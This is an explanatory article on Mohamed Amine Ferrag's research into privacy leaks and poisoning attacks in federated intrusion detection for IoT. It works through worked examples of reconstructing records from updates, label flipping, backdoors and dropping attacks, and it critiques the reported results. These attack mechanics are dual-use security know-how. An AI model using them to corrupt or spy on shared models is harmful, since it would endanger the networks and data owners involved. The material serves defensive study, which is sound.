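# Mohamed Amine Ferrag on the vulnerabilities of federated and edge learning in 6G-enabled IoT

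## Ferrag's research and how devices train a shared model

Mohamed Amine Ferrag is a computer scientist who studies the security of networked devices and of the machine-learning models that protect them. Much of his work concerns federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model without sharing their data. Each device trains a model on its own data and sends it to a server, which combines the models and sends the result back. The method suits places with sensitive data, such as hospitals, homes and factories. However, it also gives every participating device, including any that an attacker controls, some influence over the shared model.

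Ferrag earned his degrees at Badji Mokhtar–Annaba University in Algeria and finished his doctorate in 2014, according to *Mohamed Amine Ferrag*, a biography on the website of the software-engineering conference ESEC/FSE. He taught at Guelma University, also in Algeria, until 2022, and then became a lead researcher at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. He is now an associate professor of computer and network engineering at United Arab Emirates University, according to UAEU's *CIT Faculty Member Selected as a Highly Cited Researcher 2025* (2025), which announces his place on a list of 6,868 highly cited researchers.

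Three of Ferrag's works deal with the weaknesses of shared training. The earliest, *Federated Deep Learning for Cyber Security in the Internet of Things* (2021), dates from his time at Guelma and examines whether an attack detector for small networked devices should be trained in one place or across the devices. Ferrag wrote it with Othmane Friha, Leandros Maglaras, Helge Janicke and Lei Shu. They reviewed existing systems and their vulnerabilities, then trained three kinds of neural network both ways on three collections of network traffic.

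The other two works came out in 2023, after the move to Abu Dhabi. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs*, which Ferrag wrote with Burak Kantarci, Lucas Cordeiro, Merouane Debbah and Kim-Kwang Raymond Choo, tests what happens to a shared model when some participants corrupt their training data. The same five people wrote the long survey, *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things*, with Friha, Norbert Tihanyi, Djallel Hamouda and Muna Al-Hawawreh. They aimed to catalogue the attacks on such models, the datasets researchers use to study them and the available defenses.

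### Devices, detectors and 6G

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of everyday and industrial devices, such as sensors, meters and cameras, that connect to a network. Most have little memory and limited power, and many have poor security. Edge computing processes their data nearby, for instance on a gateway in the same building or a server at a mobile base station, so the data does not have to travel to a distant data center. Edge learning means training models on or near the devices.

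The shared model is usually an intrusion detection system, which classifies network traffic as normal or as a type of attack. Training it requires examples of both, but a single factory may have recorded very few attacks, and its managers may not want to share traffic records that reveal what the machines are doing and when. Shared training is meant to address both problems. In 2021, Ferrag and his co-authors reviewed a system by Khoa and colleagues that puts a filter on each factory's IoT gateway, trains it on local traffic and passes the trained model to the other gateways.

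6G is the planned successor to 5G mobile networks, and its specification is unfinished. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, calls it IMT-2030. According to ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026), an expert group agreed in February 2026 on 20 draft performance requirements for the radio link, seven of them new to 6G, and the parent study group was due to consider them for approval on 1 December. The draft covers six usage scenarios, including massive communication and one that combines AI with communication. Proposals for the radio technology can be submitted from February 2027, according to a workshop notice from ITU (2026).

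3GPP, a partnership of regional standards organizations, is responsible for the detailed engineering. According to Lipford (2026), in *June 3GPP meetings mark beginning of 6G era for public safety*, it plans to freeze the architecture of the first 6G release in June 2028, freeze the protocols that December and finalize the interface definitions in March 2029. IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the members still could not decide how operators should migrate from 5G. By late October the outline was firmer, with 5G technologies as the foundation of the 6G radio link, but Montojo (2026), in *Building the 6G standard*, still listed device requirements and deployment choices among the open questions.

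"6G-enabled IoT" was a forecast in 2023 and still is. Ferrag's experiments use datasets of IoT traffic and involve no 6G network. The arithmetic of combining models is the same over any radio network, but the experiments cannot show how well an attack would work at 6G's intended speeds or numbers of devices.

The survey argues that 6G is worth studying because AI will be built into the network itself. Ferrag and colleagues give AI three roles there. It helps run the network by predicting the state of a radio channel, reducing interference or aiming a beam, problems for which conventional methods need slow, repeated calculation. It also detects attacks, and it can itself be attacked. As examples of its weaknesses, the survey cites more than 300 conventional security flaws in TensorFlow, a widely used framework for building neural networks, and a 2019 attack on Cylance's AI-based antivirus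 product. Researchers at the firm Skylight fooled the product by adding a selected list of text strings to malicious programs. This worked on all ten of the leading malware samples they tried and on nearly 90% of a wider set of more than 380.

The last two roles overlap in an intrusion detector, which defends the network and can be attacked like any other model. That is why the survey treats "ML for security" and "security for ML" together. (Its introduction attaches the two labels the wrong way round, describing the use of machine learning against ordinary attacks as "security for ML". A reader who goes to the original should swap them.)

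### One round of federated averaging

The central rule in the 2021 experiments is federated averaging. The server and the participating devices, called clients, repeat the same four steps over many rounds. The model's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and w(t) denotes the weights after round t.

1. The server sends w(t) to the clients taking part. In the first round these are arbitrary starting values.
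2. Each client k trains the model on its own n_k records. It takes a batch of records, computes the gradient (the direction in which the error on that batch rises fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The client may go through its records several times. It ends up with its own version of the weights, w_k(t+1).
3. Each client sends w_k(t+1) to the server. This message is the client's update. The records stay where they are.
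4. The server averages the updates, giving each client a say in proportion to its number of records:

w(t+1) = Σ_k (n_k / n) w_k(t+1)

Here n is the total number of records held by the clients in that round.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose three gateways train a model with a single weight, which estimates how many connections per second a typical device opens. The gateways will use this estimate to flag devices far above that rate. The weight starts at 1. Each gateway takes one training step, which moves the weight halfway from its current value to the average in the gateway's own records.

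| Gateway | Records | Share of total | Average in its records | Weight after local training | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 9 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The contributions add up to a new global weight of 1.7. A plain mean of the three local weights would have been about 2.67, because gateway A's 100 records would have counted as much as gateway C's 600. The result also depends on which gateways take part. If C had been offline, the server would have divided by 400 records and got 2.75.

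Now suppose the gateways had pooled their data. The average over all 1,000 records is 2.4, and half a step from 1 towards 2.4 is again 1.7. This is no accident. The gradient of the error on the pooled data, g, is the average of the clients' gradients g_k, weighted by n_k/n. With a step size η, therefore:

Σ_k (n_k / n) (w − η g_k) = w − η g

When every client takes exactly one step using all its records, federated averaging gives the same result as ordinary training on the pooled records. The weight reaches 2.05 after the second round and 2.225 after the third, and it approaches 2.4 without any gateway seeing another's records.

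In practice, clients take many steps between rounds because sending a large model over a wireless link takes time and battery power. The equality then no longer holds in general, and how much that matters depends on how the clients' data differ.

### When clients hold different data

Clients have independent and identically distributed (IID) data when all their records come from the same distribution, as if someone had shuffled one big dataset and dealt it out. Non-IID data differ from client to client, as they do in most real networks. For example, a gateway in a hospital and one in a car park carry different traffic, and one may have recorded only password-guessing attempts while the other recorded only floods of junk packets.

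An example with two clients, each holding one record, shows the problem. The model predicts an output by multiplying the input by a weight w. Client D's record has input 2 and correct output 0, so its ideal weight is 0. Client E's record has input 1 and correct output 5, so its ideal weight is 5. On the pooled records, the squared error is (2w)² + (w − 5)², which reaches its minimum of 20 at w = 1. If each client instead trains until it fits its own record perfectly, the server averages the weights 0 and 5 to get 2.5, where the error is 31.25. More rounds do not help, because each client returns to its own ideal weight every time.

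Neural networks have far more weights, and real clients usually stop training well short of a perfect fit, so the damage is often milder. But clients with dissimilar data still pull the model in different directions. A server trying to detect malicious clients has to allow for honest ones whose unusual traffic can make their updates look different from the rest.

Ferrag and colleagues distinguish three types of federated learning by how the clients' data differ. In horizontal federated learning, clients record the same features for different samples; in vertical, they record different features for the same samples; and in federated transfer learning, both features and samples differ. The averaging described above is horizontal, and it makes sense only if a given weight has the same function in every client's model.

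### Three ways to arrange the training

The 2023 survey sorts edge learning into three modes according to what the devices send and who combines it.

In centralized edge learning, devices upload their data to an edge server or data center, which trains one model and sends it out. The model trains on all the data together, and non-IID clients cause no drift because no client models are averaged. However, the server holds everyone's data, and the uploads use bandwidth. The survey's abstract describes edge learning as training across distributed clients "while ensuring data privacy", which cannot be true of this mode.

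In federated edge learning, as in the example, the data stays on the clients and an edge server averages their updates. This does not guarantee privacy, because the updates can leak information about the records behind them. The server is also a single point of failure. Ferrag and his co-authors noted in 2021 that if it crashes, or someone alters the global model on it, every client is affected.

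In distributed edge learning, the devices form a peer-to-peer network without a server, and each can both train a model and combine the models it receives from its neighbors. Ferrag and colleagues call this highly scalable and fault-tolerant, since training continues when some devices fail or leave. That is fair for breakdowns, but malicious devices are harder to handle because no single party can compare all the updates, and each device has to evaluate its neighbors on its own.

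### What an attacker knows

Security researchers classify attackers partly by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and often its training method and data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

Federated learning makes white-box access easier to get. An outsider who only sends traffic past a detector has black-box access. But the server sends the current weights to every client in the round, so an attacker who takes over one cheap camera that serves as a client gets the whole model, and gets the latest version each time that camera takes part. The attacker still lacks the other clients' data and, usually, their individual updates. Results that assume a white-box attacker are therefore more realistic here than for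 a model kept on a company's servers.

### How the survey chose its literature

For each paper in the survey, Ferrag and colleagues set out to record the attacker's knowledge, the type of attack, the dataset, the learning mode and the proposed remedy. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and the libraries of ACM, IEEE, Wiley and Springer for phrases such as "Federated Learning for 6G-enabled IoT" and "ML Attacks". They kept work from 2015 to 2023 and scored it for reputation (the authors' previous work and expertise), relevance, originality and influence (mainly citations). They included the highest-scoring sources in the survey.

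This kind of scoring favors established groups and older papers. Even a serious attack published in early 2023 had hardly any time to gather citations. The survey's description of its method omits how many papers the search returned and what score a paper needed, so nobody could repeat the selection exactly. The text also mentions a quality questionnaire with ten questions, but the table lists eight. Taken literally, the rule of collecting only attacks and defenses for 6G-enabled IoT would exclude much of the basic research, which machine-learning researchers did on image data without considering mobile networks.

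The authors acknowledge that "some relevant primary sources may have been missed", and that caveat also applies to their comparison with 41 related studies. They score each study on seven topics, and only their own survey gets a "Yes" for all seven. It is also the only one with a "Yes" for datasets. But they chose the topics, and two earlier studies, by Lyu and colleagues in 2020 and Mothukuri and colleagues in 2021, also get a full "Yes" for threats to federated learning. The survey covers a wide selection of the literature up to 2023, but an attack or defense that it leaves out may still be important.

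## Detecting intrusions without pooling data, and what the updates still reveal

In their 2021 experiment, Ferrag and colleagues trained intrusion detectors on the same datasets both centrally and with federated averaging. The comparison shows how much accuracy the detectors lose when the data stays on the clients.

They used three kinds of neural network. In their deep neural network (DNN), every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the layer before. A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filters at each position along the input. A recurrent neural network (RNN) works through the input in order and carries a summary of the earlier parts forward. Trained centrally, the networks reached these accuracies:

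| Dataset | Main attacks | Best centralized accuracy | Worst centralized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-IoT | Floods of junk traffic, scanning, data theft | 96.76% (RNN) | 95.76% (DNN) |
| MQTTset | Floods, password guessing, malformed packets | 90.06% (DNN) | 89.29% (RNN) |
| TON_IoT | Backdoors, injection, password cracking, scanning | 99.98% (RNN) | 98.87% (CNN) |

Bot-IoT has more than 72 million records from a test network at UNSW Canberra. MQTTset imitates a smart building whose devices use MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol. TON_IoT combines data from IoT sensors and virtual machines. Before training on Bot-IoT, Ferrag and his co-authors deleted the source and destination addresses, because a model could otherwise score well by memorizing which machines the researchers used to launch the attacks.

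For the federated runs, they divided each dataset among 5, 10 or 15 clients, with either IID or non-IID data, and trained for 50 rounds. With three networks and three datasets, that makes 54 combinations. None of the datasets came already divided among clients, so the non-IID splits were artificial. Everything ran on Google Colaboratory, a cloud computing service, so the results cover accuracy, but not the battery power or radio time that training would use on real devices.

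With IID data, the best client, the worst client and the global model had similar accuracies from the first round, and the global models ended up close to the centralized ones. With non-IID data, the first-round accuracies were far apart. The hardest case that Ferrag and colleagues describe is a CNN trained on Bot-IoT with 15 non-IID clients. The worst client started at 1.00%, below the roughly 20% expected from random guessing among five classes. A model trained mostly on a type of traffic that is rare in the test data would be expected to score this low, because it labels nearly everything as that type. After 50 rounds, this client reached 52.98% and the global model 90.35%.

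The authors conclude that a client with very limited knowledge of attacks benefits from the others' training, but this is true only if the client runs the global model. Its locally trained model still scored 37 points lower, presumably because each round of local training pulled the shared model back towards the client's unusual records.

The federated CNN's 90.35% is also less impressive next to the centralized results on Bot-IoT, where all three networks scored between 95.76% and 96.76%. It made between two and three times as many errors as the centralized CNN.

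### Does federated training cost accuracy?

In their abstract, Ferrag and colleagues write that federated learning provides "the higher accuracy in detecting attacks". In their results section, they claim only that the federated models "approached" the centralized ones, which is what their numbers support. They also credit federated learning with better privacy, but they ran no attack on the updates and measured no leakage. They argue that a central store of traffic records gives an intruder a single place to steal everything. Avoiding this is a real advantage of leaving the data on the clients, but it doesn't show what someone could learn from the updates.

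Some earlier studies reported that federated detectors were more accurate than centralized ones. The 2021 article cites FedAGRU, a federated system that beat centralized approaches by about 8%. But results like this are hard to interpret if the researchers tuned one model more carefully or prepared its data differently. Rasool, Sohrabi Safa and Mbarushimana (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning for Intelligent IoT Botnet Detection*. They chose each network's settings by random search on part of the data, then used the same settings, data preparation and test split for centralized and federated training.

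Their centralized DNN was the most accurate at distinguishing several types of attack on Bot-IoT, and the federated models were slightly less accurate. On N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from nine devices including doorbells, cameras and a baby monitor, a federated network was essentially perfect and the best centralized one was nearly as good. So federated training seems to reduce accuracy little on these benchmarks, and there is no good evidence that it generally improves it.

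The benchmarks may be too easy to show much of a difference. Rasool and colleagues also tested a random forest, an older method in which many decision trees vote. When it only had to separate attacks from normal traffic on Bot-IoT, it made four errors, all false alarms. If a method this simple is nearly perfect, a small gap between two neural networks is weak evidence of how they would compare on a busy factory network.

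Accuracy can also mislead when the data contain far more attacks than normal traffic. In *Exploring Federated Deep Learning for Internet of Things Cyberattacks*, Hamdouchi and Idri compared 144 federated configurations on two datasets, one of them a version of Bot-IoT in which 99.64% of the records are attacks. Their best accuracy on it was 97.80%. On test data with the same mix, labeling every record an attack would score 99.64% without distinguishing attacks from normal traffic. The 2021 results need similar caution because Ferrag and his co-authors gave precision and recall for each class of traffic for the centralized models, but compared the federated ones by accuracy, which can stay high even if a model misses nearly every example of a rare attack.

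Hamdouchi and Idri also tested ways of combining the clients' work. Federated averaging and a variant called FedProx both did better than FedSGD, in which each client takes only one step per round. FedProx adds a penalty to each client's training error F_k for moving away from the global weights:

F_k(w) + (μ/2) ‖w − w(t)‖²

A larger μ keeps the client closer to w(t). In the earlier example of clients D and E, FedProx with μ = 8 converges to a weight of about 1.43 instead of 2.5, which cuts the squared error from 31.25 to about 20.9, close to the minimum of 20. Training is slower, however, because the clients' weights change less in each round.

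### Recovering a record from an update

A client computes each update from its records, and sometimes an attacker can reverse the calculation. Suppose a client trains a single linear layer on one traffic record with two features, x₁ and x₂. The layer computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where b is the bias, a constant that the model also learns. If L is the error, the chain rule gives:

∂L/∂w₁ = (∂L/∂z) x₁

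∂L/∂w₂ = (∂L/∂z) x₂

∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂z

Dividing either weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the corresponding feature. If the weight gradients are 0.6 and 1.0 and the bias gradient is 0.2, the record was (3, 5). If the two features were new connections per second and failed logins per minute, anyone with the gradients could work out both figures.

A client in federated averaging sends weights rather than gradients, but that makes little difference here because the server can subtract the weights it sent out from the ones it gets back. After one training step of size η, the weights have changed by −0.6η and −1.0η and the bias by −0.2η. The ratios between these changes are the same as those between the gradients, so the attacker doesn't need to know η.

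The calculation also works on the first layer of a deeper network if that layer is fully connected, as in a DNN. The later layers affect only ∂L/∂z, which cancels. CNNs and RNNs are less exposed to this particular calculation because they use the same weights at several positions, so each gradient mixes several parts of the input. Ferrag and colleagues rescaled each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, but this gives little protection. Real clients would need to use the same mean and standard deviation for their weights to be compatible, and anyone who knows those numbers can convert the recovered values back.

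Batches are a bigger obstacle. Suppose the batch also contains a second record, (7, 1), with a bias gradient of 0.6. The averaged weight gradients are 2.4 and 0.8 and the averaged bias gradient is 0.4, so division gives (6, 2), which is neither record. But in many networks, a unit outputs zero for some inputs and contributes no gradient for them. If only one record in the batch activates a unit, dividing that unit's weight gradients by its bias gradient recovers the record exactly. A malicious server can try to choose weights that make this happen.

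Taking several local steps helps hide the records if each step uses different ones, because the server gets only the total change and the later gradients depend on weights it never received. Repeating the step on a single record hides nothing in the linear example, because every change is still proportional to that record.

When division fails, an attacker can start with made-up records, compute the update they would produce, and adjust the records until that update resembles the real one. More records and more local steps mean more unknowns, and different sets of records may fit the update almost equally well. An attack that works on one record is therefore weak evidence about a client that trains on thousands. How well a client is protected depends on the network, the batch size and the number of local steps, and a test of detection accuracy doesn't measure it. Rasool and colleagues use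 "privacy-preserving" to mean only that raw data stays on the clients. They warn that updates may leak information but don't study that risk.

### Who can attack, and what they can learn

The aggregation server is the obvious place to attack. Ferrag and colleagues describe an intruder who takes it over and leaks the participants' data. The server holds updates rather than the data itself, so the intruder would still have to extract information from them. The article also mentions a risk that doesn't require recovering any records. By comparing updates, an attacker may work out whether a device took part in a particular task and, if the task involved known places, where the device was. For a fleet of drones, that could be the most sensitive information.

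An attacker can also be a client. The 2021 article describes an attack by Hitaj and colleagues that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which a generator produces artificial examples and a discriminator evaluates them. The malicious client uses the shared model as the discriminator and trains the generator to produce examples that the model assigns to a class held by another client. These imitations improve as the shared model does. They show what the victim's class typically looks like but don't recover an actual record. This leak matters a lot if the class consists of photographs of one person, and less if it is a common attack whose traffic pattern is already public.

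In the 2023 survey, Ferrag and colleagues describe two attacks on the finished model. In model inversion, the attacker looks for an input that produces a chosen output. Fredrikson and colleagues showed that this could reveal sensitive information in models trained on data such as medical records. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a record they already have was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues did this by training "shadow" models that imitate the target. Since they knew which records each shadow model was trained on, they could train a classifier to recognize how a model's outputs differ between those records and others. In intrusion detection, if a record of a particular break-in was in a factory's training data, the factory probably suffered that break-in.

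The survey places both attacks after deployment, when the attacker has access to a trained model. Its classification omits the possibility that someone at the server can try to reconstruct records from updates during training. Protecting the final model may not prevent this.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect what others see. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs:

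Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is called the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. Suppose δ is zero and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain record was in the training data. With ε = 0.1, seeing the output can raise this to at most 52.5%. With ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and with ε = 10 it is above 99.99%.

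The guarantee also weakens with repetition. If each of 50 rounds uses ε = 0.1 on the same data, the simplest accounting gives a total of 5, although more careful methods can prove a lower total. Its scope depends on whether D and D′ differ in one record or in all of one client's records. Protecting single records doesn't hide what a factory's traffic generally looks like, which is what the GAN attack tries to reproduce.

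In federated learning, a client usually shrinks any update above a fixed size and then adds random noise. Averaging the updates cancels part of the noise, but this takes many clients. Suppose the useful change in a weight is 0.02 and each client adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 15 clients, the noise in a plain average has a standard deviation of about 0.026, which is larger than the useful change. With 1,500 clients, it falls to about 0.0026. A small group of factories therefore loses more accuracy for the same protection than a phone company with millions of users. Detection of rare attacks is likely to suffer most, since the method deliberately limits the influence of a few unusual records.

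Ferrag and colleagues wrote in 2021 that differential privacy and similar techniques either reduce performance or require computing power that IoT devices lack, but they didn't test differential privacy in that experiment. Friha, Ferrag and colleagues (2023) later built a differentially private detector for factories, *2DF-IDS*. It has no central server, and its devices use a key exchange protocol to protect the weights they send each other. According to the 2023 survey, it detects attacks well and outperforms competing federated detectors, particularly under strict privacy settings. But the survey's summary gives neither the accuracy nor the privacy budget, ε. Readers need both to judge the detector, because it could be very accurate with an ε so large that it protects almost nothing.

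Another defense in the survey, SELENA, defends specifically against membership inference. Tang and colleagues train several models on random subsets of the data, so that each record is left out of some models' training. They then train the final model on those models' predictions for the record. This makes the final model respond to its training records much as it would to new ones. Tang and colleagues tested SELENA on shopping records, hospital data and images and reported a good balance of privacy and accuracy. SELENA protects the finished model's answers but doesn't stop a server from examining the updates, and training several extra models would be a burden for a small device.

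### Hiding individual updates from the server

Homomorphic encryption allows a server to combine clients' updates without decrypting them. With the Paillier system, which several of the schemes Ferrag reviews use, multiplying the encrypted versions of two numbers gives an encrypted version of their sum. The server can therefore add up the updates and return the encrypted total to whoever has the key. But encryption makes the updates much larger. With a 2,048-bit key, each encrypted value takes up 4,096 bits, 128 times as much as an ordinary 32-bit weight, unless the client packs several weights together. There is also a privacy risk if a client has the full key, because it could help the server decrypt another client's update.

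Truex and colleagues deal with this by splitting the key, so that a minimum number of participants must cooperate to decrypt anything. They also use differential privacy. Because nobody sees an individual update, each client needs to add only a share of the noise, and that share shrinks as more clients join. This addresses the accuracy problem, though it still works best with many clients.

PEFL, by Hao and colleagues, also combines encryption with noise. In their survey, Ferrag and colleagues present it as an intrusion detection system for industry, but it was tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The test gives some indication of the method's overhead, but not of how well it would detect an attack on a factory.

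Secure aggregation can achieve a similar result with random numbers that cancel out. Suppose gateway A's update is 5 and gateway B's is 2. They agree on a secret random number, say 37, which A adds and B subtracts. The arithmetic is modulo 100, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 99. A sends 5 + 37 = 42. B calculates 2 − 37 = −35, which wraps around to 65, and sends that. The server adds 42 and 65 to get 107, which wraps around to 7, the correct total. Either message alone could conceal any number from 0 to 99.

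Two clients are too few for privacy, since B can subtract its own 2 from the total and find A's 5. With more clients, each pair agrees on its own random number, and these numbers all cancel in the sum. For federated averaging, each client first multiplies its weights by its number of records, and the server divides the sum by the total number of records.

If B loses its connection before sending its message, the server has A's 42 but cannot cancel the 37. Practical protocols therefore need a way to remove the masks of missing clients, which is important for IoT devices that often go offline. The survey includes PPT, a protocol by Chen and colleagues that works without a central server and tolerates dropouts. In their experiments, it needed less computation than Google's secure aggregation.

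Even perfect secure aggregation reveals the sum of the clients' updates, and the clients still receive the resulting model. Membership inference remains possible, so a system may also need differential privacy. Secure aggregation also hides each client's update from the server, so the server can't check it for signs of poisoning.

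## How malicious devices corrupt the shared model

Federated averaging gives every client some control over the shared model, and the server can't see the records behind an update. In their 2023 survey, Ferrag and colleagues sort attacks on machine-learning models into eight categories:

| Category | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts training data or updates so that the model learns the wrong thing |
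| Backdoor | Makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in the input |
| Byzantine | Sends arbitrary updates from one or more clients |
| Sybil | Poses as many clients |
| Dropping | Blocks the updates of selected honest clients |
| Adversarial examples | Changes an input so that a finished model misclassifies it |
| Combined | Uses a backdoor and an adversarial example together |
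| Inference | Uses the model to learn about its training data |

The categories overlap because some describe an attacker's goal and others the means. Sybil and Byzantine attacks are largely ways of delivering poisoned updates. In the survey, Sybil attackers send them from fake clients, and the only example of a Byzantine attack, by Fang and colleagues, is a "local model poisoning attack". Clean-label attacks appear under both backdoors and poisoning.

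With adversarial examples, the attacker leaves the model alone and changes the input. One popular recipe, the fast gradient sign method, turns an input x into

x_adv = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the model's error and ε is a small number. Each feature moves by ε in whichever direction raises the error. The calculation requires the model's weights, which the server sends to every client. A combined attack such as AdvTrojan, by Liu and colleagues, first plants a backdoor whose trigger moves an input close to the boundary between two classes. A small adversarial change then pushes it across.

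### What one update can do to the average

Suppose ten clients hold the same number of records, and each honest client's update would change one weight by +1. Malicious clients send −1 instead. With three attackers, the average update is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, so the model still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. With seven, the average is −0.4 and the model gets worse.

However, the averaging rule does not limit the size of an update. If a single attacker sends −19 and the nine honest clients send +1, the average is (9 − 19)/10 = −1, which is worse than seven attackers achieve by each sending −1. An attacker can also lie about how many records it has. If the nine honest clients have 100 records each and the attacker claims 2,100, an update of −1 brings the weighted average to −0.4.

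What an attacker can do depends on their access to the device. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the device's records, and the device's software calculates the update from them. In model poisoning, the attacker controls that software and can send any numbers, including −19. Data poisoning is easier because it may only require sending misleading traffic to a device, without breaking into it.

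### How attackers make the poison

Label flipping is the simplest method. The attacker changes only the labels on the records, for example from "normal" to "attack" or the reverse. The client then trains with the same settings as everyone else, so it sends the update an honest client would send if those labels were correct.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker slightly alters some training records so that the model will misclassify one particular target, but can't choose the records' labels, perhaps because an expert assigns them. One method in the survey works on features, the numbers a network computes from a record before its final layer. Suppose the target is an intrusion with features (1, 1), and the attacker alters two normal records until their features are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The final layer is linear, so if it classifies both altered records as normal, it must also classify the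 target as normal, because the target lies halfway between them.

This works best when the earlier layers stay fixed, but in federated learning they usually keep changing, which moves the features. Network traffic is also harder to alter than a photograph, because a small change may stop a connection from working. *WeiDetect* (2025), a study of poisoning in federated intrusion detection, therefore assumes that attackers can change traffic only in ways that keep it functional.

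An attacker could plant a backdoor by taking records of password guessing, giving them an unusual combination of packet sizes and labeling them normal. The detector would still catch ordinary password guessing but miss any with that combination, so a test on clean data wouldn't reveal the backdoor. Several malicious clients can also plant different triggers for the same wrong label, an attack the survey describes as highly successful and very difficult to detect.

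An attacker who wants to mislabel a class needs examples of it, which a captured camera may not have. PoisonGAN, by Zhang and colleagues, creates artificial ones. A malicious client uses the shared model to train a generator that imitates other clients' records, as in the privacy attack by Hitaj and colleagues. The client then mislabels these imitations and trains on them.

In a dropping attack, the attacker watches the network for several rounds and then blocks traffic from selected clients, which requires no false data. In the example with three attackers, blocking four of the seven honest clients lowers the average from 0.4 to zero, and blocking a fifth lowers it to −0.2. When data are non-IID, blocking the only client that has seen a certain attack can also prevent the model from learning to recognize that attack.

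### Attacks that depend on radio

All these attacks can work over a wired network. The survey rates how strongly each one affects planned features of 6G, but much of its evidence comes from unrelated tasks. For instance, it links backdoors in recurrent networks to all four 6G features it considers, though the study it describes tested a defense on text, including news articles and film reviews.

A few attacks do depend on radio. Jamming floods a channel with noise so that devices can't communicate. Over-the-air spectrum poisoning targets a transmitter that senses the channel and uses a trained model to decide whether to send. The attacker interferes with what the transmitter senses, which causes a bad decision immediately or corrupts the data for later retraining. According to the survey, Sagduyu and colleagues found this more effective than conventional jamming. Neither attack requires 6G.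 Jamming can also serve as a dropping attack if it keeps updates from honest devices from reaching the server.

### The 2023 poisoning experiment

Ferrag, Kantarci and colleagues (2023) tested label flipping on an intrusion detector in *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs*. The digital twin in the title, a virtual copy of a physical device or network, plays no part in the attack. The researchers used Edge-IIoTset, a dataset that Ferrag and four colleagues had published in 2022. It has more than 20 million records from a test network with flame, ultrasonic and water-level sensors, among others. The records cover normal traffic and 14 types of attack, including floods, password guessing, ransomware and port scanning.

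Ten clients, of which zero, three or seven were malicious, trained a CNN for ten rounds. The malicious clients relabeled normal traffic as an attack. The server combined all the updates by federated averaging, with no defense. The paper doesn't report what share of normal records the attackers relabeled for the accuracy figures, but it was 60% in the results for individual classes with seven attackers.

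In the abstract, they report that poisoning cut the detector's accuracy on IID data from 94.93% to 85.98%. On non-IID data, accuracy fell much further, from 94.18% to 30.04%. These figures are for seven attackers after round 10, when the detector had to identify the type of traffic. They suggest that non-IID data make poisoning far more damaging. The accuracies in each round tell a different story:

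| Round | IID, 3 malicious | IID, 7 malicious | Non-IID, 3 malicious | Non-IID, 7 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.86% | 4.99% | 84.77% | 86.64% |
| 2 | 89.04% | 5.00% | 93.18% | 13.13% |
| 3 | 89.52% | 15.94% | 72.66% | 91.31% |
| 4 | 92.48% | 86.47% | 93.94% | 12.04% |
| 5 | 17.09% | 6.73% | 93.52% | 92.63% |
| 6 | 94.41% | 86.14% | 94.11% | 17.20% |
| 7 | 80.87% | 5.14% | 93.34% | 93.53% |
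| 8 | 92.79% | 85.85% | 94.04% | 75.73% |
| 9 | 20.91% | 7.55% | 93.70% | 93.99% |
| 10 | 94.33% | 85.98% | 94.00% | 30.04% |

With seven attackers, the IID model does well in even rounds and badly in odd ones from round 4 onwards, while the non-IID model does the opposite. If training had stopped after round 9, accuracy would have been 7.55% with IID data and 93.99% with non-IID data, which would have reversed the conclusion. The ten-round averages, calculated from the paper's tables, are about 39% for IID and 61% for non-IID, so by that measure the attack did more damage with IID data.

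Ferrag and colleagues don't explain the swings. Their algorithm chooses clients at random, which wouldn't normally produce such a regular pattern. Without repeated runs, it's hard to tell whether the pattern comes from the attack, the training settings or chance. The experiment shows that poisoning can make this detector very unstable, but not which kind of data is more vulnerable.

Three attackers did little lasting damage. The final accuracies were 94.33% and 94.00%, both within a percentage point of the model without attackers. But with IID data, accuracy fell to 17.09% in round 5 and 20.91% in round 9, although Ferrag and his co-authors write that it rises in each round when honest clients are in the majority. A model deployed after either of those rounds would have been nearly useless as a detector.

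They also tested a simpler detector that only distinguishes attacks from normal traffic. Even with seven attackers, it finished at 100% with both kinds of data. This is surprising, because relabeling normal traffic as an attack should directly impair such a detector.

### False alarms rather than missed intrusions

Ferrag and his co-authors also poisoned a centralized training set. When they relabeled 60% of the normal traffic, recall for normal traffic fell from 100% to 0% in all three types of neural network. Recall is the share of records in a class that the model labels correctly, so the networks labeled practically all normal traffic as attacks. The DNN's overall accuracy fell from 93.01% to as low as 21.76%. Its recall for most other classes hardly changed, which suggests that about 70% of the test records were normal.

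The false alarms were mainly for one type of attack, a flood of UDP packets. All three networks still recognized nearly every real UDP flood, but only 8% of their UDP flood alerts were correct, presumably because the authors had labeled the normal records as UDP floods.

A detector like this is useless in practice, and its operators might switch it off, which would help an intruder. But the experiment doesn't show intruders getting past a detector that is still running. Testing that would have required relabeling attacks as normal traffic.

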